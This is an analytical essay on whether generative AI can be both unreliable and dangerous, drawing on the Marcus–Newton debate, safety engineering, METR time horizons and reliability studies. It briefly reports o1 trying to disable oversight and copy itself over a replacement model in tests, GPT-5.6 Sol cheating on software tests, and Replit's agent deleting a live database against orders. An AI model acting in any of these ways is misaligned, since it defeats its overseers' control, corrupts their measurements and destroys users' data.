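# Can AI Be Both Unreliable and Dangerous?

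## The charge that the two claims contradict each other

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content after training on large amounts of data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are generative systems that learn from their training data to continue a piece of text. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and one of the technology's best-known critics, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that these models approximate how people use language and are extremely good at it. But a model can write fluently and still present a false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending mail, as well as answer. This means an agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a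 chatbot's mistakes have no effect until somebody acts on them.

Critics of generative AI often say both that it works poorly and that it is dangerous. To many listeners, these claims seem contradictory, since they see no reason to fear a system that gets simple facts wrong, or to call a dangerous one stupid. If this objection is right, each new collection of chatbot errors should reassure people, but if it is wrong, the same errors may be grounds for alarm.

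### From "stupid" to "dangerous"

Marcus in particular has faced this objection. He had spent years arguing that deep learning, the method behind these systems, was overrated. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, WIRED ran a column about him under a headline to the effect that he used to call AI stupid and now called it dangerous. The columnist asked him why, after years of complaining that AI's builders overhyped it, he now thought it powerful enough to need restraining.

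Marcus said he still thought language models were pretty dumb, but that power and intelligence are different things, and people had suddenly begun to give these systems a lot of power. He therefore did not explain the apparent contradiction as a change of mind, although the words "used to" and "now" suggest one. That spring he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, mainly, according to the Wikipedia entry *Gary Marcus*, over the near-term risks of "mediocre AI" in wide use. Scientific American's *Gary Marcus* page lists an article of his whose subtitle also makes both claims, saying that systems like ChatGPT are unreliable and could create an avalanche of misinformation. The computer scientist Alan Bundy had raised a similar worry before ChatGPT existed, when he warned about machine incompetence.

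In September 2024 an interviewer for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked Marcus whether the two views were coherent. He answered that they coexist, that some of the danger comes from AI's stupidity, and that a future AI might be dangerous for a different reason.

It takes little to show that AI can be both unreliable and dangerous, just as a car can be both slow and unsafe. The claim that AI is dangerous because it is stupid is much stronger. If it is true, evidence that AI fails is also evidence that it is dangerous, whereas the objection treats failure as evidence against danger. The remark about a future AI concerns a different machine, which might frighten people because it is clever, and today's chatbot errors do little to settle whether anyone will build it.

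### Newton's case against the sceptics

The dispute became a public quarrel in December 2024. After a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers and policy people discussed the risks of AI, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote about what he took from it in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that critics of AI fall into two main camps. Outsiders, who post on social networks and in newsletters, hold that AI "is fake and sucks". Insiders, who build or study the systems, hold that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them.

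He used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in the coming year. He thought investors get it right on average, although they sometimes misjudge an entire sector (he named cleantech and crypto). He also kept a file of uses that had surprised him. A bank in Australia reported halving its customers' losses from scams, and one system had reproduced the lost voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles.

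Newton then turned to the sceptics' record. Marcus had shown that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was terrible at arithmetic, and that its successor GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. When people tried Marcus's prompts on GPT-4, it got them all right. Newton borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's description of this pattern, in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new model fails, declares that the task requires true intelligence, watches a bigger model do it, and then looks for a slightly less trivial one. Newton argued that sceptics focus on what AI does worst while its developers keep improving what it does best.

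He drew his evidence of danger from the same rise in ability. He argued that systems had become more honest and helpful than ever and were also causing greater harm. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who said that attempted attacks on the company's systems had grown from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited test results that OpenAI had published alongside its o1 model. When testers gave o1 evidence that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. When it found planted memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself elsewhere and overwrite the new model in 2% of cases.

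This evidence is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. Moses counted attempts, and the figure does not show how many had any success or how many involved AI. Newton himself thought the o1 results were probably no reason to panic, since the tests had left the model free to be devious.

The argument about comfort does not depend on either number. People who repeatedly hear that AI is a bubble about to pop will expect the problem to disappear by itself, and they will not prepare for a world in which it doesn't. Newton conceded that Marcus does not exactly say that AI is fake and sucks, but he objected that Marcus's arguments lend academic credibility to people who do say it. This objection concerns how sceptical talk affects an audience, so a sceptic cannot answer it merely by pointing out that he worries about deepfakes. It also holds if the odds of very powerful AI are modest, because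 preparation takes time. Later events have supported Newton on the pace of progress. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, among other achievements.

The suggestion of a contradiction comes from Newton's labels. He put "sucks" on one side and "dangerous" on the other, which leaves no side for a person who believes both. But he never quite wrote that an unreliable system cannot be dangerous, and he even allowed that both camps think AI could go very badly.

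### The replies

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the pairing a false dichotomy and said that Newton had made the familiar mistake of believing that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. He gave two counterexamples. People can make propaganda or deepfakes with a system that is blind to facts, and an army could choose targets with a system known to hallucinate. He feared the second might happen soon, given OpenAI's newly announced collaboration with the defence company Anduril.

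He then said that AI is real and that he uses speech recognition and web search almost every day. He considered large language models wildly overrated but already dangerous, and his examples of the danger included covert racism and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing. He thought it was silly to claim that sceptics comfort anybody, because sceptics mostly document risks and scold those who play them down.

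Marcus conceded nearly all of Newton's argument about preparation. He would bet a lot that returns from ever larger models were diminishing, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and he thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing at once. This is the best answer anyone gave to the charge of false comfort, because it separates the forecast from the policy. A person can think powerful AI is unlikely to arrive soon and still want a treaty now. Neither Marcus nor Newton had evidence about whether Marcus's readers take away the policy or only the forecast.

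They also disagreed about what GPT-4's success on the old prompts showed. Marcus thought that the published examples were probably in the training data, and that getting a particular example right is different from no longer making that kind of error. The distinction is sound, but it makes his position hard to refute with any published example, so the fair test is a new variation that the model cannot have seen.

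Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called the framework itself "at best useless". Asking whether AI is real or fake, he argued, leaves out finances, political economy and technical detail. He also turned the accusation of a blind spot around, arguing that someone who measures the reality of AI by its hundreds of millions of users may overlook deepfakes, insurance technology and assassination drones, whose dangers don't depend on how popular a chatbot is. Newton had named some present harms, so the accusation is exaggerated, but Ongweso was right that nobody can tell from a count of users who gets hurt.

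In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024) instead asked what sceptics actually believe. He sorted them into eight groups, giving Marcus his own entry, and asked whether each group thinks AI is fake or sucks. He answered no for seven of the eight. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that scaling up language models will produce general intelligence, but many of them expect progress by other means. Sceptics in education fear that students will let the software do the thinking that school exists to teach, and Riley pointed out that a fake technology would not tempt students to do this. He answered "kind of" only for what he called the neo-Luddite wing, whose leading example was the journalist Ed Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, both from that wing.

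Riley said he was describing a movement he belongs to as he perceives it, so his taxonomy is not a survey. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Riley had placed among the technical sceptics, wrote in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), a short note on Riley's post, that his own placement sounded right. The taxonomy does establish that Newton's first camp has members, though far fewer than Newton implied. Newton's complaint still holds against those members, and others have since repeated it. Kelsey Piper, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, objected that Zitron doubts so many things at once, from AI's usefulness to its revenue figures, that he can no longer sort his doubts by plausibility.

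David Karpf, a journalism professor at George Washington University, gave the most direct answer to the alleged contradiction in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He wrote that sceptics like him think generative AI very dangerous "specifically because it does not work as-advertised". He distinguished two ways in which a new technology goes wrong. It may work as intended but have unexpected results at a larger scale, which is roughly what Newton feared. Or institutions may build it into critical systems while its flaws remain. His example of the second was Shotspotter, a system of acoustic sensors meant to tell police where somebody has fired a gun. In 2012 journalists worried about surveillance because they assumed the sensors worked. By 2024 an audit had found that the system wasted New York officers' time. By Karpf's account, police departments had spent millions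 on a product that never became accurate enough to rely on, and had harassed innocent people along the way. Karpf granted that generative AI works better than Shotspotter, and he accepted Newton's point that it is progressing rapidly.

Newton defended his position in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. According to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, he cited his own reporting on deepfakes as proof that he knew about AI's drawbacks. Disconnect agreed with the sceptics' main point, that AI can both "suck and be dangerous", but dismissed general intelligence as a science-fiction dream and faulted Marcus for believing in it, so those who rejected Newton's division disagreed about the future. Marcus's second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, called Newton's worry about superintelligence (a hypothetical system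 far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) legitimate, and argued that any defence against it has to start from a realistic estimate of how much time is left.

AI companies now face a version of the same charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes many Americans trying today's products and wondering what the fuss is about, while the companies warn of catastrophe and spend hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Critics see this as hypocrisy or as marketing by fear.

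### The charge as an argument

Neither WIRED's headline nor Newton's essay sets the reasoning out in steps. Written down, it goes like this:

1. An unreliable system often fails at what it attempts.
2. To be dangerous, a system must succeed at something harmful.
3. So the more unreliable a system is, the less dangerous it is.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and hardly anyone disputes it. The conclusion needs the qualifier "other things being equal", because danger also depends on what a system is used for. An error-prone system running a power station is more dangerous than an equally error-prone one writing limericks. The conclusion is also a matter of degree. A system that fails nine times in ten could still be somewhat dangerous on these terms, so even a sound version of the argument would show only that the critics' two complaints are in tension rather than contradictory. That would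 still be awkward for the critics, since every piece of evidence that AI doesn't work would weaken their case that it is dangerous.

The charge then depends on premise 2, which is plausible. A lock-picker who never opens a lock is little threat to anyone's house. The premise also fits the dangers that Newton named. An attack on Amazon's servers does its damage by getting in, and a model that tries to switch off its oversight is alarming to the extent that it might succeed.

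Marcus's targeting-system counterexample directly contradicts premise 2, because people die when the software gets the target wrong. His propaganda counterexample is less clear-cut. A false but convincing article fails to inform readers but still persuades them, which is what the propagandist wanted. A defender could keep premise 2 by counting the persuasion as a success, but would then have to give up the idea that a system's factual errors show it to be harmless. Karpf goes further than either example, arguing that when institutions already depend on a tool, the danger grows with its failures.

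A defender of premise 2 could argue that the danger in the targeting case lies in the officers who trusted a bad tool, much as whoever approved the drawings is at fault for a collapsed bridge. The defender could also expect buyers to drop a product that keeps failing, which would limit the damage. Shotspotter is a difficult case for that expectation, because the two newspaper reports that Karpf compares were published twelve years apart.

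## What "unreliable", "stupid" and "dangerous" mean

The case against the critics depends on the premise that a system must succeed at something harmful to be dangerous. People on both sides use "works", "stupid" and "dangerous" in several senses, and whether the premise seems true depends on which senses a reader has in mind.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does what its users want, over repeated tries and changed conditions. An amateur footballer who once scored from the halfway line has shown a capability, but a manager can't count on a repeat. A pocket calculator has few capabilities but is very reliable. Testers can separate the two properties in an AI agent by giving it the same task repeatedly. One success in five tries shows the capability, but a user who plans to leave the agent unattended wants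 five out of five.

"Stupid" can mean that a system gets poor results or that it lacks understanding. A calculator gets its sums right without understanding numbers, and a tired surgeon who understands anatomy can still cut in the wrong place. Newton and Marcus disagreed about GPT-4 partly because Newton was judging its results and Marcus its understanding, so both could be correct. A lack of understanding is indirectly relevant to danger because it gives people a reason to expect failures in unfamiliar cases, where good past scores are weak evidence of how the system will perform.

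Danger depends on at least three things: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how many people are exposed to it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the usual engineering definition of risk, which is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Greater exposure raises the frequency. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 answers about health, and another in one of every 100. If people ask the more reliable chatbot 50 million health questions a day and the other 1,000, the more reliable one gives 5,000 dangerous answers a day and the other gives 10. A forum post titled *AI demands unprecedented reliability* concludes that the more a society relies on AI, the more reliability it should demand.

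How severe a failure is depends largely on access, meaning the system's power over people, data, money, machines or other software. A model that misreads an instruction in a chat window writes a bad paragraph, but the same model with permission to delete files may delete them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as heavy-tailed, which means most are benign and a few are catastrophic. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to danger, even for a single system.

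### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Safety engineers distinguished reliability from safety long before chatbots existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that neither guarantees the other. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. But the specification may be wrong, or right for one machine and wrong for another, and then the component will reliably do the harmful thing. Strictly speaking, safety is a property of the whole system. Whether a valve that always opens on command is safe, for example, depends on what it is connected to.

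A system can be reliable or unreliable, and safe or unsafe, in any combination. The brake that holds a lift when its cable breaks is reliable and safe. A train that keeps breaking down is unreliable, but its failures are safe if every breakdown brings it to a halt on the track, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. Guidance software that had worked reliably on the Ariane 4 rocket was unsafe on the Ariane 5, which flew faster and produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket was lost within a minute of launch. Replit's AI coding assistant was both unreliable and unsafe when it deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

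Bloomfield and Rushby class the Ariane 5 accident among those that arise from unexpected interactions among components, many of which are working correctly. Leveson devised a hazard analysis method to find such interactions before they hurt anyone, by studying the people and institutions around a machine as well as its parts. Other researchers have applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and both times found hazards that nobody had recognised and that an accuracy score for the software would not have revealed.

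This weakens the inference from "it often fails" to either "it is harmless" or "it is dangerous". Critics who treat every hallucination as a hazard overlook failures that are not dangerous, like the stalled train.

### One model, two time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them as fast as they can. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses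 that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The model therefore has at least an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two working days, but a user who needs it to succeed four times in five can only give it tasks of up to about half a day.

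The gap was wider for an earlier model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A newspaper could have reported the release as a large advance or as no advance, depending on which figure it used.

The tasks must be much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's curve is logistic, meaning that the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily as the logarithm of the task's length rises. For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% divided the horizon by almost 11. If the same curve held at higher rates, 99% success would require tasks of about seven seconds, and one failure in a million would require tasks of about a microsecond. The microsecond figure is absurd,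 which shows that such a curve can't be used to estimate safety-grade reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the ones it publishes.

The gap between the two horizons also doesn't measure only inconsistency. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that always fails the same tasks is limited but consistent, and a user who knew which tasks those were could work around them.

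METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks are at least that long. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and its horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating.

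Outside statisticians have found the trend more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

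### From clean tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of the results. METR itself calls them "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) suggests how much worse. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its researchers' assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In the spring, Mythos Preview already had an even chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person 16 hours, at least four times as long as the assignments on which OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time.

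Agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Naam used company data of this kind to estimate an 80% horizon for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests. His comparison with METR's hours exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because METR times people who are new to a project, and somebody who knows it well may need as little as a tenth of that time. Even a tenfold correction would not close the whole gap. But OpenAI's success rates on these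 assignments at least doubled in seven months, which suggests the low numbers are not an upper limit.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of them. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Critics who say AI lacks judgment and enthusiasts who say it is improving exponentially can both cite this update.

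### Measuring reliability directly

A Princeton group that includes Arvind Narayanan measured reliability separately from average success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took four categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures kill people, and divided them into twelve metrics. The categories cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs (consistency), handles small changes in its conditions (robustness), can predict when it is likely to be wrong (predictability) and avoids serious damage when it fails (safety).

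They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the group used only the other 26. Each agent did every task five times. The group also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agents had broken rules, such as checking a customer's identity.

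Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that fails once in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds exactly half the time over many runs scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the group wanted a measure that doesn't depend on capability. Most critics who call AI unreliable mean something broader, since they would hardly call a system that is always wrong reliable. Low scores support their complaint, but an agent could score high and still be unreliable in their sense.

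Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA, although the models became substantially more accurate. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the group merely reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to solve a task and uses a different one each time.

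Other findings give the critics less support. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, though on GAIA that confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and each company's most capable models had the best compliance scores. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. On these tests, more capable models were safer, but their consistency lagged behind. This fits neither the view that AI gets more dangerous as it improves nor the view that nothing has improved.

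The group's safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a grave violation in 1% both score 0.99, though few companies would consider them equally acceptable. The researchers left safety out of their overall average because the average would hide rare disasters.

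Two benchmarks are a narrow base for claims about a whole industry, and the researchers acknowledge that different metrics or different software around the models could give different results. They also discuss the objection that enough capability would make the idea of reliability redundant. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, so the gap between capability and reliability must close at that point, but their results concern agents that are far from it.

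### One failure in a million

An agent working at its 80% horizon fails 200,000 times in a million, far more often than engineers accept when they certify dangerous machinery. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands as an example of "rarely", where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. They put the usual requirement for critical computer control systems at less than one in a billion. America's aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

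That comparison is too harsh, because the engineering standards count only dangerous failures, while METR counts all failures, and most failed coding tasks hurt nobody. But nobody knows the rate of dangerous failures well enough to compare it with the standards. Testers would need about three million trials in a row without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million demands. Each model in the Princeton study went through 130 ordinary runs of the customer-service tasks. Even 130 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

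Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing has to be backed by a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, which they consider infeasible for present AI. They recommend assuming that the AI will fail and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that engineers can verify and that step in when the AI does something unsafe. A system built this way can be much safer than the model inside it. The approach needs a definition of "unsafe" that a guard can check. Engineers can write one for a train's speed but will struggle to write one for legal advice. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which may itself require AI.

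### Three kinds of harm

The dangers that critics and their opponents name differ in how much success they require. Harm from error happens because a system fails at its task. Error-tolerant harm is harm that a user can bring about even if the system fails often, because he can throw the failures away or because poor work is good enough for his purpose. Harm from success happens only if the system performs a difficult task well. Most of the examples from the quarrel between Newton and the sceptics fit one of these kinds:

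| Danger | Kind of harm | If the system failed more often |
|---|---|---|
| An army chooses targets with a system that hallucinates (Marcus) | From error | More harm |
| Police respond to false reports of gunfire (Karpf) | From error | More harm |
| Software discriminates in employment, insurance and housing (Marcus) | Mostly from error | Usually more harm |
| Propagandists flood the internet with false articles and deepfakes (Marcus) | Error-tolerant | Little change |
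| Students let a chatbot do their thinking (Riley) | Error-tolerant | Little change |
| A model disables the controls on it (Newton) | From success | Less harm |
| A superintelligence outmaneuvers people (Newton) | From success | Less harm |

The last column applies only if people keep using the system. If it failed so often and so visibly that everyone gave it up, its errors would stop causing harm. Harm from error is therefore probably worst at intermediate reliability, when a tool works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes harmful errors that checks would catch.

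Whether a product causes harm through success or through error depends on how it is used. The early fear about Shotspotter was surveillance, a harm from success, while the later complaint was false alarms, a harm from error. Discrimination can also be either kind of harm. If an insurer wants a fair estimate of each customer's risk, a biased estimate is an error, but if it wants to get rid of certain customers, the biased tool may do exactly what it wants.

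The premise that danger requires success is true for harm from success, so a record of failure is somewhat reassuring there. For error-tolerant harm, a system only has to succeed occasionally, or at an easy version of the task. The premise is false for harm from error. Evidence that AI doesn't work can therefore suggest that one danger is lower and another is higher, so critics who cite it have to say which danger they mean.

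### When the two claims do contradict each other

Some pairs of complaints are still inconsistent. "AI can't do it" and "AI is dangerous" contradict each other when they are about the same system, at the same time, doing the same task to the same standard. If a harm requires a system to do a task well, anyone who predicts the harm contradicts themselves if they also deny that the system will be able to do the task that well.

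"AI cannot do the job" and "AI will take the job" can both be true, because a worker can lose a job even if no machine can do it properly. The employer decides, and the employer's standard may be lower than that of the worker or the customer. A company may accept worse answers to customers' questions because they cost a fraction as much, or it may dismiss people because it believes a salesman's promise. Software can also take over part of many jobs, so that three people do the work of four, even though it could not completely replace any one of them. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. A critic can cite such a success rate in support of both claims.

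The complaints do contradict each other if the critic makes them stronger. Someone who says AI does the work too badly for any employer to keep using it cannot also predict that it will permanently replace most of the workforce, because permanent replacement requires employers to find its work good enough. Mistaken dismissals would still hurt people, but employers would have to hire again.

The claims "it cannot write working code" and "it will write dangerous code" need more care, because dangerous code can be defective or malicious. A defective program that will not start harms hardly anybody, since no one can use it. A more dangerous one passes its tests, goes into service and exposes customers' records a month later. To write that program, the system has to produce code that works but isn't secure or dependable, so the critic should say that it cannot write secure or dependable code.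 Taken literally, "it cannot write working code" is also false, since OpenAI's figures show that its agents could write working code even in the area where they did worst.

Malicious code has to run to do damage, so anyone who claims that a model can never produce a working program cannot consistently warn about computer viruses written by models. The milder claim that a model's programs usually fail is consistent with that warning when an attacker can easily try again. But it greatly weakens warnings about attacks that require a model to complete a long series of difficult steps on the first try, with nobody to correct its mistakes. Critics contradict themselves if they say that no model can complete such a series and also that today's models will soon bring down a power grid by doing so.

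## How errors do harm when a weak system has real powers

The critics' strongest case is about harm from error, because a system causes it by failing. Marcus made that case in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He still thought that large language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. In the near term, he worried about "MAI risk", his term for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used.

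### The argument about mediocre AI

Marcus didn't number his premises, but the argument goes like this:

1. Systems such as GPT-4 make mistakes.
2. Huge numbers of people use them.
3. Developers are giving them access to the world, through other software and through people.
4. How much harm something can do depends more on its power, which often comes down to its access, than on its intelligence.
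5. So a system can do serious harm without being very intelligent.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Newer models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, but the argument requires only that they make some. Premise 2 has become more clearly true since 2023. ComplexDiscovery, summarising Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms had adopted AI. Much of this use is probably people asking chatbots for text, so these figures don't show how many systems can act on their own.

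Marcus supported premise 3 with little more than the plans of Adept.AI, a startup that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Today many companies sell agents that run commands and manage accounts. Their access ranges from reading a few files to using everything on a laptop. A system can also do harm through someone else's access. The forum post *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes an AI agent inside Meta that posted an answer without approval. An employee followed its bad advice, and for a while staff could see sensitive data they were not supposed to see.

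Premise 4 is the most contestable. Marcus supported it by observing that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Rearick, who writes an AI newsletter, describes a payroll contractor who withdrew money from his colleagues' bank accounts instead of paying them, which made their cheques bounce. It was presumably a simple human mistake, but it affected the whole staff because the contractor had access to everyone's account.

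Marcus and Rearick are talking about power that people give to an AI system, which the system doesn't have to be clever to receive. One of Rearick's readers objected that nothing suggests a dumb AI could ever gain or seize unlimited power. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a weak system to take power by force or cunning, but it doesn't address Marcus and Rearick's concern.

The premise is still too strong if it means that intelligence hardly matters. A cat on a keyboard in a power station probably won't get past the login screen. A system needs enough skill to use its access, and people tend to give more access to systems that seem skilled. Marcus needs a weaker premise, that serious damage often takes only modest skill once somebody has granted the power. This is enough for the conclusion if "serious" means something like a deleted database. Marcus also wrote about terrorism and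 nuclear war in the same essay, but there he was mostly imagining criminals deliberately using the models, and he said nobody had any idea how likely such outcomes were.

### Counting the expected harm

A simple formula shows how the premises work together:

expected severe harms = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × share of those that are severe

Suppose people use a system a million times a day and it makes an error in 0.1% of uses, or 1,000 errors a day. If 20% of them go uncaught, that leaves 200, and if 1% of those cause severe harm, the system causes 2 severe harms a day. Now suppose another system makes errors in 1% of uses, ten times as often, but people use it only 1,000 times a day. At the same rates, 2 of its 10 daily errors go uncaught, and it causes an average of 0.02 severe harms a day, or one every 50 days. As with the two health chatbots, the more accurate system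 does more harm, in this case a hundred times as much.

The table adds two variations on the first system. All the figures are invented.

| System | Uses a day | Error rate | Not caught | Severe | Severe harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, widely used | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 1% | 2 |
| Error-prone, little used | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Accurate, widely used, nobody checks | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 10 |
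| Accurate, widely used, much less access | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A person choosing between the first two systems should still pick the accurate one, which causes 2 severe harms per million uses, compared with 20 for the other. The hundredfold difference matters to regulators and insurers, who have to deal with the total harm.

Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. If the error-prone system improves tenfold, to an error rate of 0.1%, and its users stop checking its work, the share of errors that nobody catches rises from 20% to 100%. That is a fivefold increase, so the harm per use still falls by half. Carelessness alone can't cancel out the improvement in this example, but more users or wider access could, because their effects aren't limited to a fivefold increase.

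The last row helps explain what is right about premise 4. Although developers have never eliminated a language model's errors, an owner can completely prevent some kinds of severe error in an afternoon by removing the permission they require.

The last factor in the formula has to be the share of *uncaught* errors that are severe, which may be very different from the share of all errors that are severe. Suppose that 1% of the first system's 1,000 daily errors are severe, but that these happen so fast that people stop only one in ten of them. The system then causes 9 severe harms a day, not 2. The formula also treats all severe harms as equal, although a death is much worse than a lost inbox.

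It also leaves out what would have happened without the AI. If people used to do the same million tasks with an error rate of 0.3%, and the other factors were the same, they caused 6 severe harms a day and the AI prevents 4 of them. If the tasks are new, the AI adds 2 severe harms a day. The argument about mediocre AI has the same gap, since it shows that an unreliable system can do serious harm but not that people would be safer without it.

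### Three agents that deleted things

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The agent writes and runs code from requests in plain language. By SaaStr's account, it deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had forbidden any changes at the time and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the data because Replit used the same database for testing and for the live app, which SaaStr had not realised.

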